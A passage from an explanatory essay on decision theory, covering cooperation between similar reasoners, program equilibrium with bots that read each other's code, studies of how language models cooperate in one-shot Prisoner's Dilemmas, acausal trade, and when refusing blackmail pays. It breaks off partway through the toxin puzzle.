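But overall agreement can be a very poor guide to s. Two strangers who each defect nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons, will choose alike 82% of the time. Neither one's choice depends on the other's, so s is zero. If you cooperate with such a person, you lose a point and gain nothing.

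Ordinary resemblance between people may fall far short of the threshold for cooperating, mainly because it often comes from a shared background. People from the same town or profession often behave alike because they grew up with similar habits. In TDT's diagrams, a shared upbringing is like the gene in the chewing-gum case, in that your decision has no influence on it. The resemblance counts only if the other person is working through the same question in the same way. Someone who cooperates out of loyalty or defects out of fear probably isn't, and someone who has never considered whether similar reasoners should cooperate is unlikely to reach a conclusion that depends on yours.

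Even two people who follow TDT have to estimate s, and they may disagree. If you estimate 0.6 and the other player estimates 0.4, you cooperate, they defect, and you get nothing.

Oesterheld (2017) is sympathetic to this kind of cooperation in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, but thinks it has few implications for how agents on Earth should treat each other. We usually have other evidence about what people will do, so we learn little more from our own choice. People also have many ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as reputation, friendship and the prospect of meeting again. None of these reasons depends on TDT, and they seem to us to explain nearly all the cooperation people see.

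### Superrationality

The argument for cooperating with similar reasoners is older than TDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two agents who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. J. V. Howard later compared the players to two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. Since both players will make the same decision, each should choose the act that is better when both perform it.

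Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983, using "super" to mean inclusive, as in "superorganism". In Oesterheld's adaptation of his thought experiment, 20 people receive the same letter and must each reply with C or D, without communicating. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the person who replies $5. If everyone replies C, each gets $38, and if everyone replies D, each gets $5. If only one person replies D, that person gets $43.

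The threshold here is much lower than in the two-player game. If each of the other 19 players has a chance s of running your computation, cooperating brings you an expected 19 × $2 × s, or $38s, and costs you $5. Cooperating therefore pays once s exceeds about 13%. A large group of somewhat similar people can give you as much reason to cooperate as one person who is very similar to you, at least when each cooperator benefits everyone else.

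Oesterheld distinguishes a letter telling the participants that they are all highly rational from one telling them that they all think alike about odd problems of this kind. The first is a weaker basis for cooperating, because a follower of CDT can agree that rational people will all give the same reply and still say that the reply is D. Howard's comparison has a similar weakness, since two students who do the same sum can't make the answer larger by preferring a larger one. The argument for cooperating needs some reason to think that the answer is still up to the people working it out.

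In TDT, the computation behind a choice compares the possible acts and outputs whichever one ranks highest. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, but it is narrower than Hofstadter's idea. Hofstadter thought that knowing the players were similarly able was enough to justify cooperating, whereas TDT requires their choices to depend on the same computation.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s to theories in which rational players assume that their opponents reason as they do. He compared such players to a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was "correct" and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. TDT avoids this objection in principle, because it recommends defecting when s is low, but the objection still applies to anyone who overestimates s.

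*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes an evidential approach that recommends cooperating in more cases than TDT does, because an agent can treat its own deliberation as evidence about anyone who deliberates similarly.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs, unlike people, can inspect exactly how another player will decide. Suppose two people each write a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

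For example, a program now known as CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one author switches to a program that defects, the codes no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot also defects and each program gets 1 point.

A follower of CDT would submit CliqueBot too, because the text of your program causes the other program to cooperate. The game is still close to Newcomb's problem, since each program acts on a reliable prediction of the other's choice. Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work on this game.

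CliqueBot's weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other over a difference as irrelevant as an added comment. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program can't solve this by running its opponent to see what it does, because the opponent may run it in turn, and the two would then simulate each other forever.

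A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

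Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result isn't obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem likely to wait for each other and both defect. Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and stronger systems. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove that sentence only about statements it can already prove. This may be surprising, since people trust proofs and might expect a system to prove the sentence about every statement.

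Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof runs as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the first does. So if A has a proof, B is true.
2. The first FairBot works the same way. So if B has a proof, A is true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B.
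4. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4, because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can also prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't assume at the start that either program cooperates. Both programs would defect only if no proof existed, and step 5 shows that one does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a similar proof to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium. An author who replaces one of them can't get 3, because the remaining FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

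Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and under some conditions even if they use different sets of axioms. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result also holds for a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 2 points when it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

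- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second because it also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system could prove anything, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself.

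The table shows how many points each program in the left column gets against each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot exploits programs that cooperate with everyone, which may look like a fault. Barasz and colleagues defend it with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of starting a large outbreak, but it almost never does. On paper, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Caring about the other player's welfare would change your payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.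 This seems a good defence within the theory, but it also confirms how little the theory has to do with being nice. It recommends cooperating with players whose cooperation depends on yours, which excludes unconditional cooperators.

No program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write another that defects against it alone and cooperates with all the rest. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, because their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. They see no direct implications for people, who read each other far less well than these programs do.

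### Copies of one AI model

AI systems fall somewhere between programs that read each other's code and people who guess each other's motives. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) notes that full transparency is often unrealistic while partial transparency is common, and studies agents that get some information about how similar they are.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models use such information in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as above. They told each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times, so the individual rates are rough.

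When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it did, six of the nine models behaved much as the formula recommends. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. One of the six, Gemini 3 Flash, switched from defecting to cooperating much more sharply when the researchers let it reason for longer, which is closer to what the theory predicts. The other three models did not fit the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

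Most of the models could apply a threshold to a similarity score, but they were much worse at judging whether the score measured any dependence between the players' choices. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. People may make the same mistake. The researchers cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

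When a language model decides whether to cooperate, expecting the other player to make the same decision seems to matter more than being the same model. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself. TDT would recommend this if the correlation came from a shared computation.

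Training can also push copies towards defecting. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the players really were copies of one model, Kimi K2.6. The payoffs were those above with 1 subtracted from each. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator averages about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07, so the training makes defection more likely. This continues until every copy defects and gets 0, although they would all get 1 by cooperating.

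After 70 steps of this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The result makes sense because the scoring method, like CDT, changes one answer while holding the others fixed. The experimenters say they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to find, and that they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. They also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

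### Agents who never meet

Some writers have extended the idea from players in the same game to agents who can never communicate or affect each other, and call the result acausal trade. For example, two agents might live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One wants more music to exist and the other wants more forests, and both care about what exists everywhere in the universe. Each could make ten units of what the other wants by giving up one unit of what it wants itself. If each can work out that the other would do this only if it did the same, both have a reason to do it, and each ends up nine units better off.

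Prediction takes the place of a contract here. An agent that planned to take the benefit without paying would get nothing, because the other agent would foresee this. The arrangement resembles two FairBots, except that neither agent can read the other's code. Each has to work out from general reasoning that the other exists, what it wants and how it decides, and the other has to do the same in return. These are severe requirements. (If agents can trade in this way, they could perhaps threaten each other too, which is the idea behind Roko's basilisk.)

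Oesterheld's argument for cooperation across a large universe needs less than this. No agent has to predict a particular partner. The argument has five steps:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains many intelligent agents whom we can never observe or influence. It might be infinite in space, or it might be one of many universes.
2. Some of these agents think about problems like this one as we do, so their decisions are correlated with ours.
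3. Some of them have different goals from ours, and care about what happens in places they can't reach, including here.
4. We can sometimes do a lot for their goals at little cost to our own.
5. If we do so, that makes it more likely that they do the same for our goals, and we gain more than we gave up.

His example is someone whose only goal is to reduce suffering, in a place where little suffering remains. That person can go on reducing it, for a gain of 1, or create a happy and inventive society that would be worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting events. Her world already has plenty of both, but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If her help would be worth 100 to the first person, the threshold from the two-player formula is only 1%.

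He concludes that all the cooperating agents should pursue the same goal, a sum of what they each want, weighted so that each gains equally from the compromise. Nobody has to repay anyone directly. You might help agents who can't help you, because your decision is also correlated with those of agents who can. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. He calls this an "extraordinary claim" and says that many of the questions it raises need much more research.

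### Objections to cooperating across the universe

A follower of CDT will reject the whole argument, since nothing we do affects these agents. But people who accept cooperation between copies can also doubt it.

One reason is that the correlation may be too weak. The agents whose decisions depend most on yours are near-copies of you who mostly want what you want, so you have little to gain by trading with them. The gains come from agents who decide as you do but want something different, and it is unclear how common they are. Oesterheld replies that goals and ways of reasoning can vary independently, so two agents with opposed aims may still think about cooperation in the same way. His reply is plausible for EDT, which needs only a correlation. For TDT, it again raises the question of how abstractly to describe a computation, because two agents with different goals are running the same computation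 only if the description leaves out their goals.

Another reply is that large numbers can make up for weak correlation. In the game with 20 players, 19 possible cooperators brought the threshold down to 13%, and a vast universe might contain far more. But the expected gain is still proportional to s, which could be zero or too small for even a vast population to make up for. Some agents' choices might even be negatively correlated with yours. A large population makes the estimate of s matter more without making it more reliable.

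Your own choice is comparatively informative about a distant agent, because you lack the other evidence that outweighs it when you predict people on Earth. This is a reasonable argument for cooperating under EDT, but it carries less weight under TDT, because knowing nothing about an agent does not make it more likely to run your computation.

Even if the correlation is strong enough, you still have to know what the distant agents want. If you guess wrong, you make a sacrifice that helps no one. They face the same difficulty in helping you. If each side has only a one in ten chance of helping as intended, the expected value of the other's help in the example above falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Oesterheld thinks we can find at least weak evidence about what such agents value, for instance by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. He also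 suggests leaving much of the work to our descendants, who should be better at it. This may well be the most sensible policy, but it means the argument gives people little specific guidance now.

Agents who want to cooperate must also settle on a bargain. A Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but agents with many different goals could compromise in many ways, and each would prefer a compromise that favours its own goals. Even programs that read each other's code face this problem. Barasz and colleagues say that adapting FairBot and PrudentBot to other games would turn those games into bargaining problems without providing a way to resolve them. In their example, three agents must divide a prize, and they lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. The problem is harder for agents who never meet, because they can't make each other offers.

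Oesterheld's equal-gains rule is meant to solve this, since agents who reason alike should all arrive at the same weights. But to equalise gains, they need a common scale for how much outcomes matter to agents with very different goals, and he acknowledges that this is difficult. Two reasonable scales could produce different weights. Agents who chose different weights might still do better than if each had pursued only its own goals, so the problem seems more likely to reduce the gains than eliminate them.

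## Why does it recommend refusing blackmail?

Writers on TDT use "blackmail" more broadly than most people do, to mean a threat to do something that would hurt both sides, made only because the threatener expects the victim to give in. It need not involve a secret. The argument for refusing is that if the threatener's expectation depends on the victim's decision procedure, a victim whose procedure is to refuse gives the threatener no reason to make the threat.

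### The Countess and the Baron

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a model of Yudkowsky's in *The Blackmail Equation*. A countess and a baron have had an affair, and both would suffer if it came out. The Countess can pay the Baron or not, and the Baron can then reveal the affair or keep silent. Revealing it costs each of them 100, and a payment moves 10 from her to him. The Baron's payoff comes first:

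| | The Countess pays | The Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| The Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Because the Baron acts last, he can adopt a tactic, which fixes his response to each thing she might do. He has four to choose from, and he works out how she would reply if she took each one as settled:

| The Baron's tactic | Her best reply | He gets | She gets |
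|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last tactic, blackmail, earns the Baron the most. It works only if he can commit to it and she believes that he has. But since she pays, he never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong points out that the Baron could also promise to burn down his own palace without changing the calculation.

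The Baron succeeds because he considers how her choice would change with his tactic, while she treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

One reader of the post asked what stopped the Countess from having committed never to respond to blackmail. Suppose she has a policy of refusing, and the Baron knows it. Blackmail would now earn him −100, because she won't pay and he will have to reveal the affair. The best he can do is keep silent, which leaves them both with 0. (This assumes that he hasn't already bound himself to carry out the threat regardless.)

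TDT is meant to give her this result without a commitment. If the Baron predicts her by working through her reasoning, the output of her computation determines both how she would respond to a threat and whether he makes one. If she sets the output to "pay", he threatens her and she gets −10. If she sets it to "refuse", he doesn't threaten her and she gets 0, so she refuses.

Yudkowsky also argues, in a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. Threatening a rock is pointless because it can't respond, so an agent that loses money to threats would do better to ignore them. It should still respond to offers of trade, which leave it better off. He makes an exception for adversaries who want to punish a particular decision algorithm and will accept a loss to do it.

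### What CDT and EDT do

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who has the system's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly writes a computer virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, only a $100 million payment from the system within a day can stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

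If the system follows CDT, it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein compare the policies of always paying and never paying. A system that never pays loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, Mechanical Blackmail, to compare all three theories. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's choice perfectly, and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. When the program runs, it sends the victim a blackmail letter.

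Followers of CDT and EDT both pay when the letter arrives. They take it as given that the program is running, so they are choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Yet both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

A follower of FDT considers what its decision function returns when it receives such a letter. If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and the victim loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she never runs the program and the victim loses nothing, so FDT recommends refusing. TDT agrees only if its followers don't take the letter's arrival as given, and its 2009 rule doesn't make clear whether they do.

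Soares and Fallenstein agree that a follower of CDT can fix the problem in the virus case by choosing whole policies instead of single acts, but they describe a variant, Retro Blackmail, in which this fails. The researcher copies the system's original code, and the system then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher allows for this chance in the prediction.

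A system that follows CDT would not rewrite itself to refuse, because it reasons that the researcher is studying the old copy, which nothing it does now can affect. If the copy is going to pay, the researcher will attack anyway, and the system would then rather be able to pay than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend $49 million to avoid being made into a refuser. A system that treats its own choice and the copy's as outputs of one computation rewrites itself to refuse, expects the copy to do the same, and escapes the attack. The full argument for refusing therefore requires logical dependence between the two choices, as well as policies.

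### XOR blackmail

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, EDT is the only one of the three theories that recommends paying. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what you would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of these is true:

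- You have no termites, and you will pay.
- You have termites, and you won't pay.

When the letter arrives, a follower of EDT reasons that paying would mean there are no termites and refusing would mean there are, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so a follower of CDT refuses. A follower of FDT also refuses, because the output of its decision function affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested.

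Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version of the case shows how much EDT can lose. An investor faces a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost $150 million, and the message asks for $100 million. An investor who would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, and so loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An investor who would refuse loses $150 million only if there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. The tickle defence doesn't help, because a follower of EDT pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly.

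XOR blackmail isn't blackmail in the sense used above, since the predictor doesn't threaten to cause any harm. It gets money from people who confuse receiving good news with causing a good result. Because CDT also recommends refusing, the case gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. The two theories differ only about what would have happened if the victim had paid. A follower of CDT thinks the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would make a perfect predictor wrong, while a follower of FDT thinks no letter would have come.

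| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

### The conditions for refusing

These examples build in everything that the argument needs. Outside them, refusing protects you only if the threatener meets three conditions:

1. They predict your policy well enough.
2. They threaten only people they expect to pay.
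3. They lose something by carrying out the threat.

Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 and always does $10,000 of harm to anyone who refuses. They read your policy correctly with probability q, whichever policy you have. If your policy is to refuse, they threaten you only when they misread it, so refusing costs you (1 − q) × $10,000 on average. If your policy is to pay, they threaten you only when they read it correctly, so paying costs you q × $1,000 on average. Refusing is cheaper only if q is greater than 10/11, or about 91%.

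| How the threatener chooses victims | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Reads policies with 95% accuracy | $500 | $950 |
| Reads policies with 80% accuracy | $2,000 | $800 |
| Threatens everyone | $10,000 | $1,000 |

An accuracy of 80% would be impressive in someone guessing how a stranger will behave under pressure, and it isn't enough here.

In general, refusing makes sense only if q is greater than the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the demand, so a smaller demand requires a more accurate predictor. If the threatener with 95% accuracy asks for $500 instead of $1,000, refusing still costs $500 on average, but paying now costs $475. A follower of the theory should therefore pay, and a clever blackmailer who knows this will keep the demand low.

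Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result. In one version of Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer always threatens payers and threatens refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. Once the error rate passes 0.1%, it pays. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

The prediction also has to depend on your reasoning, as in Newcomb's problem. A blackmailer who guesses from your job and income that you will pay may be right about 95% of people in your position. But they would make the same guess whatever your policy was, so a policy of refusing wouldn't deter them.

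Some threateners ignore predictions altogether. They may be too careless to make any, or they may find it easier to threaten everyone and see who pays. Refusing them costs $10,000 and paying costs $1,000. Even a few of them can change the best policy if you can't tell them apart from the others. Suppose a fraction r of threateners threaten everyone, while the rest read policies with 95% accuracy. The average costs are:

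- Refuse: 10,000r + 500(1 − r)
- Pay: 1,000r + 950(1 − r)

Refusing is cheaper only if r is below 1/21, or about 5%.

The threatener's own losses matter because they give the threatener a reason to be selective about whom to threaten. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener $2,000 and a successful threat earns $1,000, the threat is worth making only against someone more than two-thirds likely to pay. If carrying it out costs nothing, the threatener should try it on anyone who might pay. And if the threatener would enjoy the harm or profit from it, your refusal doesn't discourage them.

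### Telling a threat from a trade

As Armstrong notes, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over you that the Baron has over the Countess. Each makes your payoff depend on what you do and leaves you to respond. Yet a follower of TDT goes along with the predictor and refuses the Baron. The obvious difference is that going along with the predictor leaves you better off than if it had never appeared, while going along with the Baron leaves you worse off.

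Armstrong turns this into a definition in another post, *extortion and trade negotiations*. He compares the possible outcomes with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. A situation counts as extortion if:

- The threatener does best when the victim surrenders.
- The victim prefers the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either the default or backing down.
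- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

In ordinary bargaining, each side threatens to walk away, but walking away only returns both to the default. The definition of blackmail is clear when everyone agrees on the default, but often they don't. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as making the threats.

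*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, raises the deeper problem of why the default outcome should affect your choice when you already know it didn't happen. But without a default, the post notes, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, and someone could describe not blowing up your car as a charitable gift. Writers have proposed several defaults, and each has problems.

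One way to distinguish a threat from a trade is to compare what the other person would do if you refused with doing nothing. Someone who demands money not to blow up your car is making a threat, because blowing it up takes effort. A shop that keeps its goods until you pay is offering a trade, because it does nothing to you if you refuse. If a passer-by offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000, this test also counts his offer as a trade, since he could have walked on, but many people would call it extortion.

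**Doing what one ought to do.** This baseline handles the drowning child, because the passer-by ought to save her for nothing. It also makes the answer depend on moral questions that the two sides may dispute. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions a drug dealer who will stop selling to an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The dealer ought not to be selling drugs, so by this baseline he is only threatening to do what he should. But the customer expected the sales to continue and experiences the demand as a threat.

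In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the law professor Einer Elhauge (2016) calls a threat contrived if the threatener would not have carried out the act had they been unable to make threats. If they would have done it anyway, they are giving a warning. Suppose a supplier says it will stop deliveries unless you pay more. If its costs have risen so much that it would have stopped anyway, you benefit from knowing, and a higher price may suit you both. If it would otherwise have kept delivering at the old price, the threat is contrived.

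Elhauge's test doesn't depend on how someone words a demand or whether they mean it. If a threatener takes steps to guarantee that they will act, but only to support the threat, the threat is still contrived. A threat to do something lawful can also be contrived. The US government once threatened to withdraw existing Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme. The Supreme Court struck the threat down as coercive, and Elhauge defends the result, arguing that the threat was contrived.

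This seems the most useful baseline for someone deciding whether to refuse, because they can use it to check whether the harm would come even if threats gained the threatener nothing. Its weakness is that the answer can depend on how far back the imagined world starts to differ from the real one. Armstrong describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and offers to sell them the pictures. The offer looks like a warning if the couple wandered into a shot that the photographer meant to publish, but like blackmail if the photographer waits where couples tend to meet. Or perhaps the photographer works there without planning to catch couples, and photographers who worked elsewhere have gone out of business. This photographer might publish the pictures anyway, yet the pictures exist only because couples pay.

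A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed that the baseline should be how the other party would act if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives, and applied this to the drowning child. The passer-by's demand for money is blackmail if he would have saved her had he thought you couldn't respond. If an AI that cares only about making paperclips asks for the same sum, it is offering a trade, because it would have let her drown had it thought you couldn't respond.

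The same reader saw that an agent could exploit this by making itself sadistic, since it would then want to hurt you anyway and its threats would count as offers. You could reply that it became sadistic only because it expected you to respond, but this again means deciding how far back to look. Another reader objected that the idea of an agent that can't respond to incentives isn't well defined.

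One way to distinguish blackmail from trade is to ask whether you want to be chosen for the offer. You want traders to choose you and threateners to choose someone else, so you could accept an offer only if being known to accept such offers is good for you. TDT and its successors already recommend something close to this, so the test isn't an independent way to recognise blackmail. You still have to work out how other people would treat you under each policy, which is the hard part of the original decision. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that the word may describe how it feels when your mind has already advised you not to cooperate. If so, someone following a slogan such as "never give in" still relies almost entirely on intuition to decide what counts as blackmail.

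### Lawful enforcement

Law enforcement can closely resemble blackmail. If a court seizes your property because you didn't pay a fine, it imposes a cost on you and spends public money to do so, though it would rather you had paid. The no-threat baseline doesn't clearly separate the two, because a government might not impose many of its penalties if it couldn't announce them in advance to deter people. Elhauge sets aside cases where the government has the power to order someone to act, because other legal rules already settle whether it may compel them.

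For someone deciding whether to refuse, it matters more that legal enforcement usually fails the conditions above. Courts don't normally excuse people for being likely to resist, and they may have reason to enforce an order even at a loss because other people are watching. A person known to refuse therefore gains no protection and bears the full penalty. This holds whether or not the law is just, so the argument for refusing blackmail gives no reason to defy the law, even to someone who sincerely regards its demands as extortion.

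### Avoiding the classification

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops an idea, which it credits to Baumann (2017), meant to reduce the harm from threats without first deciding which demands are fair. Suppose you send an AI agent to bargain for you, and you fear that someone will threaten to do Y, which would hurt you badly. You make the agent care just as much about preventing Z, which you don't mind. A threatener can then get the same response by threatening Z, and if the bargaining fails and they carry it out, you lose little.

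Unlike a commitment never to give in, giving the agent a new goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so they have no reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about Z, and a threatener who ignores the new goal can still threaten Y. The new goal also doesn't make the agent less likely to pay, unless its owner also makes it less willing to give in to threats of Y.

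## Should you keep refusing once the threat has arrived?

A follower of FDT who receives a blackmail letter may refuse to pay even when refusing will now hurt them far more than paying. Most academic critics think this is a mistake. They accept that it can be useful to be the kind of person who refuses, because blackmailers will tend to choose someone else. But they say this doesn't make refusing the better act once the threat has arrived. Defenders reply that nobody can be that kind of person without being willing to refuse when the letter comes.

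### Donald and Stormy

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If Stormy demands hush money, Donald can pay or expose her as a blackmailer. Exposing her would also make his indiscretion public, so both would suffer, and he would rather pay. Stormy foresees this and blackmails him. If Donald were irrational and she knew it, she would expect him to expose her and would leave him alone.

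Decision theorists have usually taken such cases to show that irrational people sometimes do better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that exposing Stormy is rational. Schwarz answers with a starker example. You can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, so you may face the demand even if you follow FDT. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be "insane" not to pay. Refusers are less likely to be blackmailed, but he argues that this doesn't matter because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

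His conditions remove the ordinary reasons for refusing. In real life, a blackmailer who has been paid once often comes back for more, and other people may hear that you pay. A follower of CDT can refuse for those reasons, since refusing now causes fewer demands later. Schwarz's example leaves only the reason specific to FDT and its relatives, that someone who would refuse is less likely to be threatened in the first place.

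The example is less damaging than it looks, because most followers of FDT would pay too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the rule in the previous section they should refuse a demand for $1 only if the blackmailer misreads fewer than about one person in a million. For a blackmailer that accurate, Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational. Schwarz admits that he can't settle the disagreement, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

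Schwarz also points out that an agent doesn't need FDT to deter blackmailers. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin Stormy along with himself than submit, he prefers to expose her, and CDT recommends doing so. Stormy then has the same reason to leave him alone as she would if he followed FDT. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved the problem this way, by giving people pride and concern for others instead of a new decision theory. This plausibly explains why refusing can feel right even when it leaves you worse off. But pride, like FDT, deters only blackmailers who take it into account, so it doesn't stop one who threatens everyone.

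### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar gap between a useful intention and a harmful act, in a puzzle that grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive hours before it is time to drink, and you may keep it even if you change your mind.

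If the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10, your payoffs are:

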